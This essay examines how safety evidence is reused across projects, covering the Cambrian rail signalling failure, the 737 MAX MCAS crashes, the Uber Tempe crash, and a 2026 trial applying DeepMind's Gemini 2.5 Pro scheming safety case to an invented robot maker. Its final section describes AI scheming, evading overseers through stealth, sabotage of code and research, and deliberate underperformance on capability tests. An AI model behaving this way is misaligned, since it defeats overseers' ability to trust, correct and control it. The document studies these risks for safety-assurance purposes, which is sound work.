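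The hazard log included a requirement that the screen always match the data in the radio block centre. Ansaldo's records linked this requirement to validation test 27, but RAIB found nothing in that test that would have shown whether the system met it. Ansaldo also could not produce a written analysis of what would happen if a thread stopped.

The safety argument also depended on another project, in which Ansaldo was adapting the same Spanish software for a French high-speed line. Ansaldo's Cambrian safety report, which Network Rail countersigned, stated that the French product met its safety requirements and argued that the Cambrian modifications preserved that safety. The report did not mention that the French design was still unfinished.

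The French project later moved its temporary limits into non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. It did so because track maintenance staff worked the GEST terminal in a different place from the signallers, who would have had to ask them to verify the limits after every restart. The change also happened to remove the weakness that later caused the Cambrian failure. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, even after the system entered service, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

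EN 50129 has three levels of safety case, and GEST lacked the one for a generic product. SNCF, the French national railway, had not asked for one. Hitachi later told RAIB that nobody could have written one, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB nevertheless concluded that a rigorous process of this kind would probably have exposed the design flaw.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed the gap and raised an observation in its most serious category, because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the correct French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied with SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. The review raised five points about GEST, all of which SNCF and Ansaldo had since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this as proof of an independent assessment and closed its observation before GEST had entered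 service on the French line. The doubt was still unresolved, because the review had a different scope and came from an earlier stage of another project. If the observation had stayed open, Network Rail's review panel would have had a clearer view of the missing safety case.

Network Rail's own review also missed the problem. Network Rail had little experience of the technology, so it hired contractors who had worked on similar systems and set up expert review groups. But it did not ask the groups or the assessor to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically. Another body checked the system against European rules on compatibility between railways, but those rules did not require it to look closely at GEST.

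The signallers and drivers had even less information about the failure. In Hitachi's laboratory tests, the failed server briefly displayed the message "unknown exception". At Machynlleth, where the signallers worked, that message would have appeared on a terminal in an equipment room that was normally empty, and neither the training nor the user manual mentioned it. The flags marking the limits on the signallers' screen would also have reappeared all at once instead of one by one as usual, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for this. Drivers were supposed to know the limits from their weekly notices, but RAIB suggested that they may trust the cab display over their memory of those notices.

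In a statement that RAIB published with the report, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, compared digital systems to collections of "black boxes". He thought it was especially hard to know how a box might fail when the buyer had bought it off the shelf or imported it from another application.

### What happened to the recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway regulator, followed them up in a series of letters with the same title as the accident report. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2020) describes the technical solution, which was to store the speed limits in non-volatile memory, as on the French line. This solution also involved reuse, because Hitachi would use a later French version of GEST for the speed limits and keep the old Cambrian version for information about trains.

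The new arrangement entered service in May 2022, and Stewart (2024) reported that tests had shown the 2017 failure could not recur. The claim that the system now met level 4 was based mainly on compliance with the railway software standards rather than on those tests, since no amount of testing can guarantee how software will behave. Earlier editions of the same standards had applied to the original system, so the strength of the claim depends largely on whether people followed them more carefully this time.

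RAIB also wanted a mandatory procedure for Network Rail's work as a client, including what to do when a project relies on a system already accepted elsewhere. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, published *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications* in September 2022. Stewart (2023) closed the recommendation, noting that Network Rail's licence requires it to follow this standard or an equivalent.

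ORR accepted, largely on the basis of written answers, that Hitachi had reviewed its own safety processes. ORR had asked how Hitachi recorded its analysis of partly failed systems and used that analysis to prevent future errors. Hitachi replied "See previous response", referring to a general description of its procedures. The remaining recommendations led to a library of case studies and to instructions for saving data before a restart.

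The new standard's effect is hard to judge. In *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m*, RSSB credits it with significantly reducing the number of incidents involving software, but gives no incident figures. RSSB had forecast the same £8.2 million benefit over five years when it introduced the standard, and those five years do not end until September 2027.

There is better evidence for a March 2019 software update meant to reduce the restarts, because somebody counted them before and after the change. A year later, Network Rail had recorded no restarts since the update, according to its reply in Stewart (2021). If restarts had continued independently at an average of ten a year, the chance of a year without any would have been e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

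### What an accident report can establish

Accident reports are strongest when they explain a mechanism. Searchers recovered both inertial units from the Ariane wreckage, and the board could read their memories, inspect the code and compare the results with simulations. It considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt".

RAIB had less evidence, because staff restoring the train service had deleted the database and allowed new data to overwrite some of the logs. Hitachi built a replica of the system and tested it, and RAIB requested further tests. Database corruption was the only explanation anyone found, but RAIB could only call it probable. RAIB's findings about the design process are more secure, because they come from the project's documents and would hold even if something else had stopped the thread. A similar investigation of the triage assistant would need the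 March version of the model, which the developer has retired.

Claims about what would have prevented an accident vary in strength. The Ariane board could be confident that a test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault, because a simulation later did so. RAIB had no such demonstration for the missing product safety case. It wrote only that it was "possible" that Network Rail's panel would have demanded more assurance if the assessor had left its observation open. RAIB also did not try to discover exactly how Ansaldo overlooked the flaw, because it expected to learn little more from doing so now that everyone's processes had changed.

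Experts can also accept the same facts and disagree about the cause. The Ariane board blamed errors in the specification and design of the software. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real fault was reusing a component without a contract that stated its assumptions. The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure* cites a critique by Ken Garlington, who thought Jézéquel and Meyer had not shown that their preferred programming method would have caught the error more reliably than other measures. Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, attributed the accident to faulty systems engineering alone. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because a better programming language would not have put the rocket's trajectory into the specification. Le Lann also acknowledged that all these analyses assume the board's report contains every relevant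 cause, so having several of them adds little independent evidence.

Neither investigation can show how often reused evidence misleads people. Investigators start from a failure that somebody noticed, and on the Cambrian line three drivers had already passed without reporting anything. Investigators also have no reason to study cases that go well. Nobody wrote a report about the previous restart, on 27 September 2017, which loaded every speed limit correctly.

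Suppose 1,000 projects reuse a component, 300 of them lose track of a condition of use, and 3 of those 300 have an accident. All three accident reports will describe a lost condition, although only 1% of the projects that lost one had an accident. If only three projects had lost a condition and all three had accidents, the reports could look the same, but the risk from losing a condition would be 100 times as high.

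## Accident reports: facts that did not reach regulators or operators

The Cambrian signallers were responsible for catching a fault that their screen could not show. Two better-known investigations also concern systems that relied on an operator to correct their failures. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted movement of the 737 MAX's tail, and Uber assumed that a safety driver would brake when its self-driving car did not. Neither company tested its assumption under realistic conditions, and regulators had too little information to object.

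### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017, was an older 737 design updated with larger engines. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing loses lift if this angle becomes too large. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

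MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a single sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A faulty sensor could therefore make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

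This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. It happened again on 10 March 2019 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States.

The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. This team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined what Boeing expected of pilots. Both teams had only preliminary reports on the two crashes.

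### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and a military tanker already used a similar function. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in early 2016. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

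According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aeroplane with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that the change did not require a new assessment because high speed was the critical case.

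The NTSB adds that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change, and that Boeing did not change the hazard's classification. Both accounts can be true, because a simulator session can show how a pilot copes with a given movement of the tail but does not cover all the ways the new software might cause that movement.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because the tanker already had it. The review team thought they should have treated it as new, because the MAX version worked differently in important respects. As with Ariane's guidance unit, earlier use made the function seem more familiar than it was.

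Boeing also had an analysis of how failures in one system affect others, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, nobody used the analysis to examine what would happen if just one sensor gave a wrong reading. That failure was much more likely than the worst case, MCAS had made it dangerous, and it occurred on both accident flights.

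Boeing's calculation made the reliability target for MCAS easier to meet. Boeing classed an MCAS failure in flight conditions that aeroplanes rarely enter as "hazardous", which required a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. It assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the aeroplane being in those conditions, so the system itself could fail with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001). The review team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure is meant to help choose flight tests, and that using it this way is not standard practice. The multiplication also treats the two events as independent, although an MCAS failure can push an aeroplane out of normal flight.

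### How the FAA delegated the checking

The FAA allows approved companies to check parts of their own designs on its behalf. Selected employees do the checks, and FAA staff oversee them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected to how little the FAA knew about MCAS when it delegated the work, but not to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use in some form.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical specialists to each Boeing programme. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

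The FAA's specialists would have learned little from the documents in any case. Boeing had described MCAS by revising older 737 paperwork, so the description was scattered over several documents. The certification plans did not mention the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets".

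Boeing's rules also made it difficult for employees acting for the FAA to ask the agency's engineers informal questions. These employees had to try to settle a problem inside the company first, and had to file a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers. The review team found signs of undue pressure on them. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is a judgement about what people would have done, so nobody can test it the way engineers tested the Ariane software.

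### What pilots' manuals left out

A draft of Boeing's operating manual for flight crews described MCAS. Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had no formal process for getting every discipline to agree. The FAA approves a separate, shorter flight manual, but its guidance let Boeing put most procedures in the operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval.

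The removal also affected the FAA board that decides what training pilots need. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board was not fully aware of MCAS and could not have known its information was incomplete.

Other investigators were harsher about Boeing's motives. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and another about Boeing rejecting an indicator light for it. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

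### The response Boeing assumed and the one crews could give

Boeing told the NTSB that it made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming, which means moving the stabiliser back.
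- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA therefore knew the general assumption about pilots, but its specialists did not know how much the safety of MCAS depended on it. From these assumptions, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It also concluded that several activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would re-trim after each.

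Boeing had pilots respond to the failure in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore faced one problem, without competing alarms. On the accident flights, the wrong sensor reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, which triggered more alerts. The crews had to work out which problem to handle first while the nose kept going down.

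On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved it for nine seconds, or about 2.4 degrees, and the captain began to counter the movement about three seconds after it stopped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that a larger movement and a higher airspeed both make the stabiliser harder to turn by hand. The engineering simulator the review team tried at Boeing did not reproduce that resistance.

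A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely, so pilots could respond as Boeing had assumed. But what happened after the flight shows how knowledge gets lost between operators. According to the NTSB, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. The NTSB's account of that report does not mention the moving stabiliser or the switches the crew had used to stop it.

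After the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the electric trim switched off. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, but the stabiliser was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before impact the electric trim was working again, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time. The FAA had sent operators the missing information by then, but the response was still harder than Boeing's analysis had assumed.

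NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the agency's announcement that both crews had reacted differently from how Boeing and the FAA expected. He added that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

### Certification after the MAX

Boeing's redesign made safety depend less on the pilots. Air101 (2019) reported testimony by Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, that MCAS would compare two sensors and not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also act only once unless the underlying problem had gone away. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

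The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a failure, and asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. US law now requires the FAA to validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings or the review of safety assessments for critical design features of airliners. Manufacturers must also give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew.

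These duties address the two main gaps in the MCAS case. Their value depends on whether the FAA has people who can judge assumptions about pilots. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found very few such specialists on the agency's certification staff.

### Tempe: how the software lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own self-driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses data recorded in the car to reconstruct what the software did.

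The system detected Herzberg with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify the object. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane.

Each time the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions when making a new prediction. It kept changing Herzberg's class, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object while she walked steadily across the road.

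| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
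| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it did not do so for people away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking a pedestrian's movement, and for that it had to keep the pedestrian's classification unchanged for long enough.

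### The missing second and the disabled brakes

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently.

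The system gave no warning when the one-second wait began. After the wait, Uber's design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe, and by then braking could not prevent it. The system sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver started to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within that limit, it would still have been going 30 to 35 mph at impact. If it had reached its braking limit instantly, it would have slowed to about 17 mph. The four seconds that the software had already spent misjudging her path mattered more than the delay.

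The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person drove the car and switched off when Uber's system took control. Volvo had made this possible, and both companies told the NTSB that the systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Federal safety standards did not require emergency braking, so switching it off broke no federal rule.

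Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a real Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

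The NTSB accepted that Uber had a technical reason for switching the system off, but criticised it for not replacing the system with another safeguard. Uber solved the radar and braking problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* and similar proposals call for engineers to check how components work together. The engineers here had done so and found a conflict, but their solution relied on the safety driver to make up for the missing automatic braking.

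### The safety driver as the last safeguard

Uber assumed in its design that an attentive driver would notice a hazard and take over in time. Drivers were instructed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. On the night of the crash, the driver's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

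The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision, because research in many fields has found that people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails. As a system gets more reliable, its operator gets less practice at noticing failures and has more reason to expect none. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode.

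Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet made it easier to record events and one-person crews let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. A second person might have noticed the phone. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber later acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' task was.

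Uber already had evidence that drivers did not always behave as its design assumed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video recordings showed the company that 18 of them had broken its phone policy. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem, so the 18 cases do not show how common phone use was. But they were reason enough to test the assumption properly, which Uber could have done with cameras it already owned.

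Uber trained its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and the drivers routinely met them, but the software did not treat crossing there as a pedestrian's likely goal. Uber developed, integrated and deployed the system itself, so this information did not have to pass between companies. The training also covered the system's limitations, but the NTSB's description of it does not mention the one-second wait, so it is unclear whether drivers knew that the car would neither brake nor warn them during that second.

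Arizona officials knew less than the drivers did because the state required no application or safety plan for a test car with a person inside, and Uber submitted none. The officials therefore had no document describing the disabled brakes, the wait or the change to a single driver.

### Testing rules after Tempe

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car, a camera that detected when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had removed the one-second wait, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. The result is plausible, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied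 in detail. Uber sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in January 2021, before completing the wider safety management system it had promised.

The NTSB disagreed with federal and state regulators about how much a company should have to prove before testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. NHTSA presented these as a way to build public trust and encourage industry norms. The NTSB wanted the assessments to be compulsory and NHTSA to evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California.

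States had responded unevenly. In guidance published in July 2018, Pennsylvania asked companies for measures against inattention and, for testing above 25 mph, either a second person in the car or extra driver training. Its permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but, as of the NTSB's report, had not changed its rules for other companies testing with a person in the car.

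In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and in 2025 it amended the order to reduce reporting. The reports give the agency evidence it previously lacked, but the order does not require a company to submit its assumptions about safety drivers before testing begins. Under such an order, NHTSA could have learned about Uber's disabled brakes only after the crash.

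## A trial: using an AI developer's safety case at a customer's company

In 2026, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues simulated a handoff using a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. One team reviewed the case from outside. Barrett and Bloomfield then worked with a second team, whose members played the staff of a fictional robotics company that hoped to rely on the case.

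### DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Their argument is meant to hold even if the model has such goals, because it is hard to prove that a model has none.

According to DeepMind, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness. Stealth here means escaping the notice of the people who oversee the model, and situational awareness means finding out and using facts about where and how the model is running. A model that lacked either ability therefore could not do the harm. DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework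 Report* (2025) names the three threats DeepMind had in mind: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

DeepMind based the requirement for expert stealth on a comparison with employees. Oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so DeepMind reasoned that a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill to succeed. The argument therefore depended on how well Google supervises its staff and systems, as well as on what the model could do.

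### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. To avoid groupthink, the reviewers each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before discussing it. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe.

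The reviewers could not tell how much harm counted as severe because the safety case did not define the term. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to continue, so they took one from New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance: a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

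DeepMind also supplied no description of the system its safety case covered. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone, or the model with the software, tools and stored memory that let it act on a company's computers. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers' own description of a realistic system had eleven components, including the people who assign and approve the work. In their view, DeepMind had tested only one, the language model.

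The purpose of the case was unclear too. Google cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played a part in the decision to release the model, but Google's safety framework described the company's approach to this risk as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying a release to encouraging other researchers. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google explained that it did not yet attach explicit risk acceptance criteria to its tests for this risk because the methods were so new. This makes the case look more like research, but the reviewers judged it by the standards of a deployment decision. Some of the documents they found missing, such as a hazard log, may have been unnecessary for a research paper. Still, a customer reading the case could not have known how much to rely on it.

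Several doubts remained. DeepMind had listed some of them, including the possibility that economic pressure would weaken oversight, and said that the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers added other doubts. For example, DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could on the tests, and a model that deliberately did badly would look less capable than it was.

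To check the comparison with employees, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had happened under ordinary oversight. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, so nobody had to evade oversight to cause them. The CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary oversight can miss a severe mistake, but it doesn't show how often oversight would stop deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

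The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's conclusions. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Results from two of the five stealth tests counted slightly against DeepMind's conclusions. For situational awareness, too, support was weaker for real use than for the test tasks. These ratings are judgements, and the reviewers chose not to give numbers because any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

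They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and the tests. They found the argument clear, the tests thoughtful, and the discussion of possible weaknesses more explicit than in most public justifications for releasing an advanced model. They considered the gaps typical of the field. A developer that publishes less gives reviewers less to criticise, so a long list of faults in one published case does not mean that other developers' cases are better.

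### An invented robot maker tries to use the case

Barrett and colleagues then asked whether a customer could build on DeepMind's work. A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and decision-makers at "RobotCorp", an invented company. Its robots work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software, which would make development faster and cheaper.

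RobotCorp already had a safety case for code written by people, so the team focused on the new risks from the agent. It defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the working life of the robots built with the agent's code. The company would accept a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that using the agent for three months would cause such harm.

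The team divided this allowance of 1 in 10,000 among three sources of harm, assigning 1 in 20,000 to malicious people and 1 in 40,000 each to the agent's mistakes and to scheming. It worked on the scheming part and left the other two to separate safety cases outside the project. It recorded as an open doubt that nobody had justified the 1 in 10,000 target.

RobotCorp could not confirm figures this small by watching the agent. When no test produces harm, the upper limit on the risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a scheming risk above 1 in 40,000 would therefore take 120,000 independent three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years of use at one company. The firm had to rely on an argument for why harm was unlikely, and it hoped to take part of that argument from DeepMind.

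### Why the case did not transfer

DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where the company could make assumptions about its own oversight. In contract terms, Google's oversight was part of the assumptions A, and the absence of severe harm was the guarantee G. RobotCorp could not show that A was true, because it was buying the model without the organisation around it. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a case about control, since a true inability claim would hold no matter who supervised the model.

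The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. If severe harm starts at $1 billion, a software fault that cost $200 million would be compatible with DeepMind's claim, even though it would be 20 times RobotCorp's $10 million limit. The hundredfold gap between the thresholds is partly a product of the exercise, because the reviewers supplied the $1 billion figure and the trial team chose the $10 million one. Firmer evidence that the thresholds differ is that DeepMind had given a self-driving car crash as an example of harm that is not severe. A robot killing one factory worker would presumably not count as severe either, though it would be unacceptable to RobotCorp.

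RobotCorp's safety case inherited the known doubts about DeepMind's argument along with the argument itself. By the end of the trial, the team's table listed 18 doubts about RobotCorp's case. Eleven concerned the inherited argument, and none of those was fully resolved. The team also looked for useful simplifications in DeepMind's argument, meaning statements that are not literally true but are close enough for the decision. It considered four, such as treating a person's stealth as equivalent to an AI system's, and accepted none, because three lacked enough evidence and the team had already replaced the fourth.

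DeepMind had not offered the safety case to customers, so the fact that it didn't fit RobotCorp is not evidence that it was wrong for Google. The mismatch in scope is the trial's best-supported finding, because anyone can compare the setting DeepMind stated with a customer's. How much the open doubts matter is more debatable, because the team took many of them from a review that Barrett had led.

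### How the company narrowed its decision

RobotCorp first asked whether to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. After examining DeepMind's case, the team limited the proposal to a coding agent for product developers. This kept the agent away from RobotCorp's safety engineers, whose tools and evidence it might otherwise have affected. The team also added RobotCorp's own safeguards and restricted its claim to a particular model version, surrounding software and set of permissions. A change to any of these would require new tests before the agent regained its full permissions.

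Even this smaller proposal had too little evidence, because the team had described the safeguards but had no results showing that they worked. The team therefore replaced the decision to deploy with a decision about whether to keep paying for safety work. The head of product development would make this decision at a project review and could reverse it later. Deployment would need a separate decision once the evidence existed.

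On the Cambrian line, the assessor had closed a serious doubt by relying on a review with a different scope. RobotCorp's team instead left its doubts open and changed what it was asking permission to do. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, but the team still has to justify the new decision. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the cost of further safety work with the expected gain in productivity, a comparison that an executive deciding whether to fund the work would want.

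The trial exposes problems better than it shows how companies behave. RobotCorp faced no product deadline and no competitor already using the agent, and the team could not question Google as a large customer might. A real firm might have found the same gaps and deployed the agent anyway. The team also chose to study scheming because DeepMind had published a case about it, so the trial cannot show whether evidence about other risks would transfer better.

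The people involved also had some stake in the result. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both studies, and Bloomfield had helped to develop the method that the teams used to examine the arguments. The trial's main purpose was to test an extension of that method, which checks whether decision-makers understand a safety case. The second study therefore does not independently confirm the first. A stronger test would use a real customer, several developers' documents and reviewers who had not already criticised them.

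### A safety package to go with the model

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply a package of safety information for customers who use their models as components. They borrow the idea from the safety manuals and application conditions in the standards for cars, industrial equipment and railways. The package has three parts, shown here with invented examples for the hospital's triage assistant.

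| Part | What the developer supplies | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The assumptions behind each safety claim, and what the integrator must do to keep them true | The claim holds only if a nurse assesses the patient before seeing the model's suggestion |
| Failure analysis | Known ways the model can fail or come under attack, with information on how likely and serious they are | The model tends to underrate the urgency of frequent visitors |
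| Capability results | Test results for an identified configuration, in a form that helps the integrator judge how strong its safeguards must be | Scores for the March version without web search, which do not cover its successor |

Conditions of use would have saved RobotCorp the most time. If DeepMind had attached the condition "valid only under Google's internal oversight", the team could have ruled out the safety case on the first day. But RobotCorp would still have had to build its own oversight and prove that it worked. A developer could also write conditions so strict that few customers met them.

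The failure analysis would be more useful to RobotCorp but harder to produce, since no developer can list every way its model fails. Parts of the list could also help attackers. The external reviewers accept that developers may need to withhold details for security or commercial reasons. They suggest that developers say what evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. A small integrator might then have to rely on a reviewer's summary, which, like the hospital's sales summary, could omit the reasoning.

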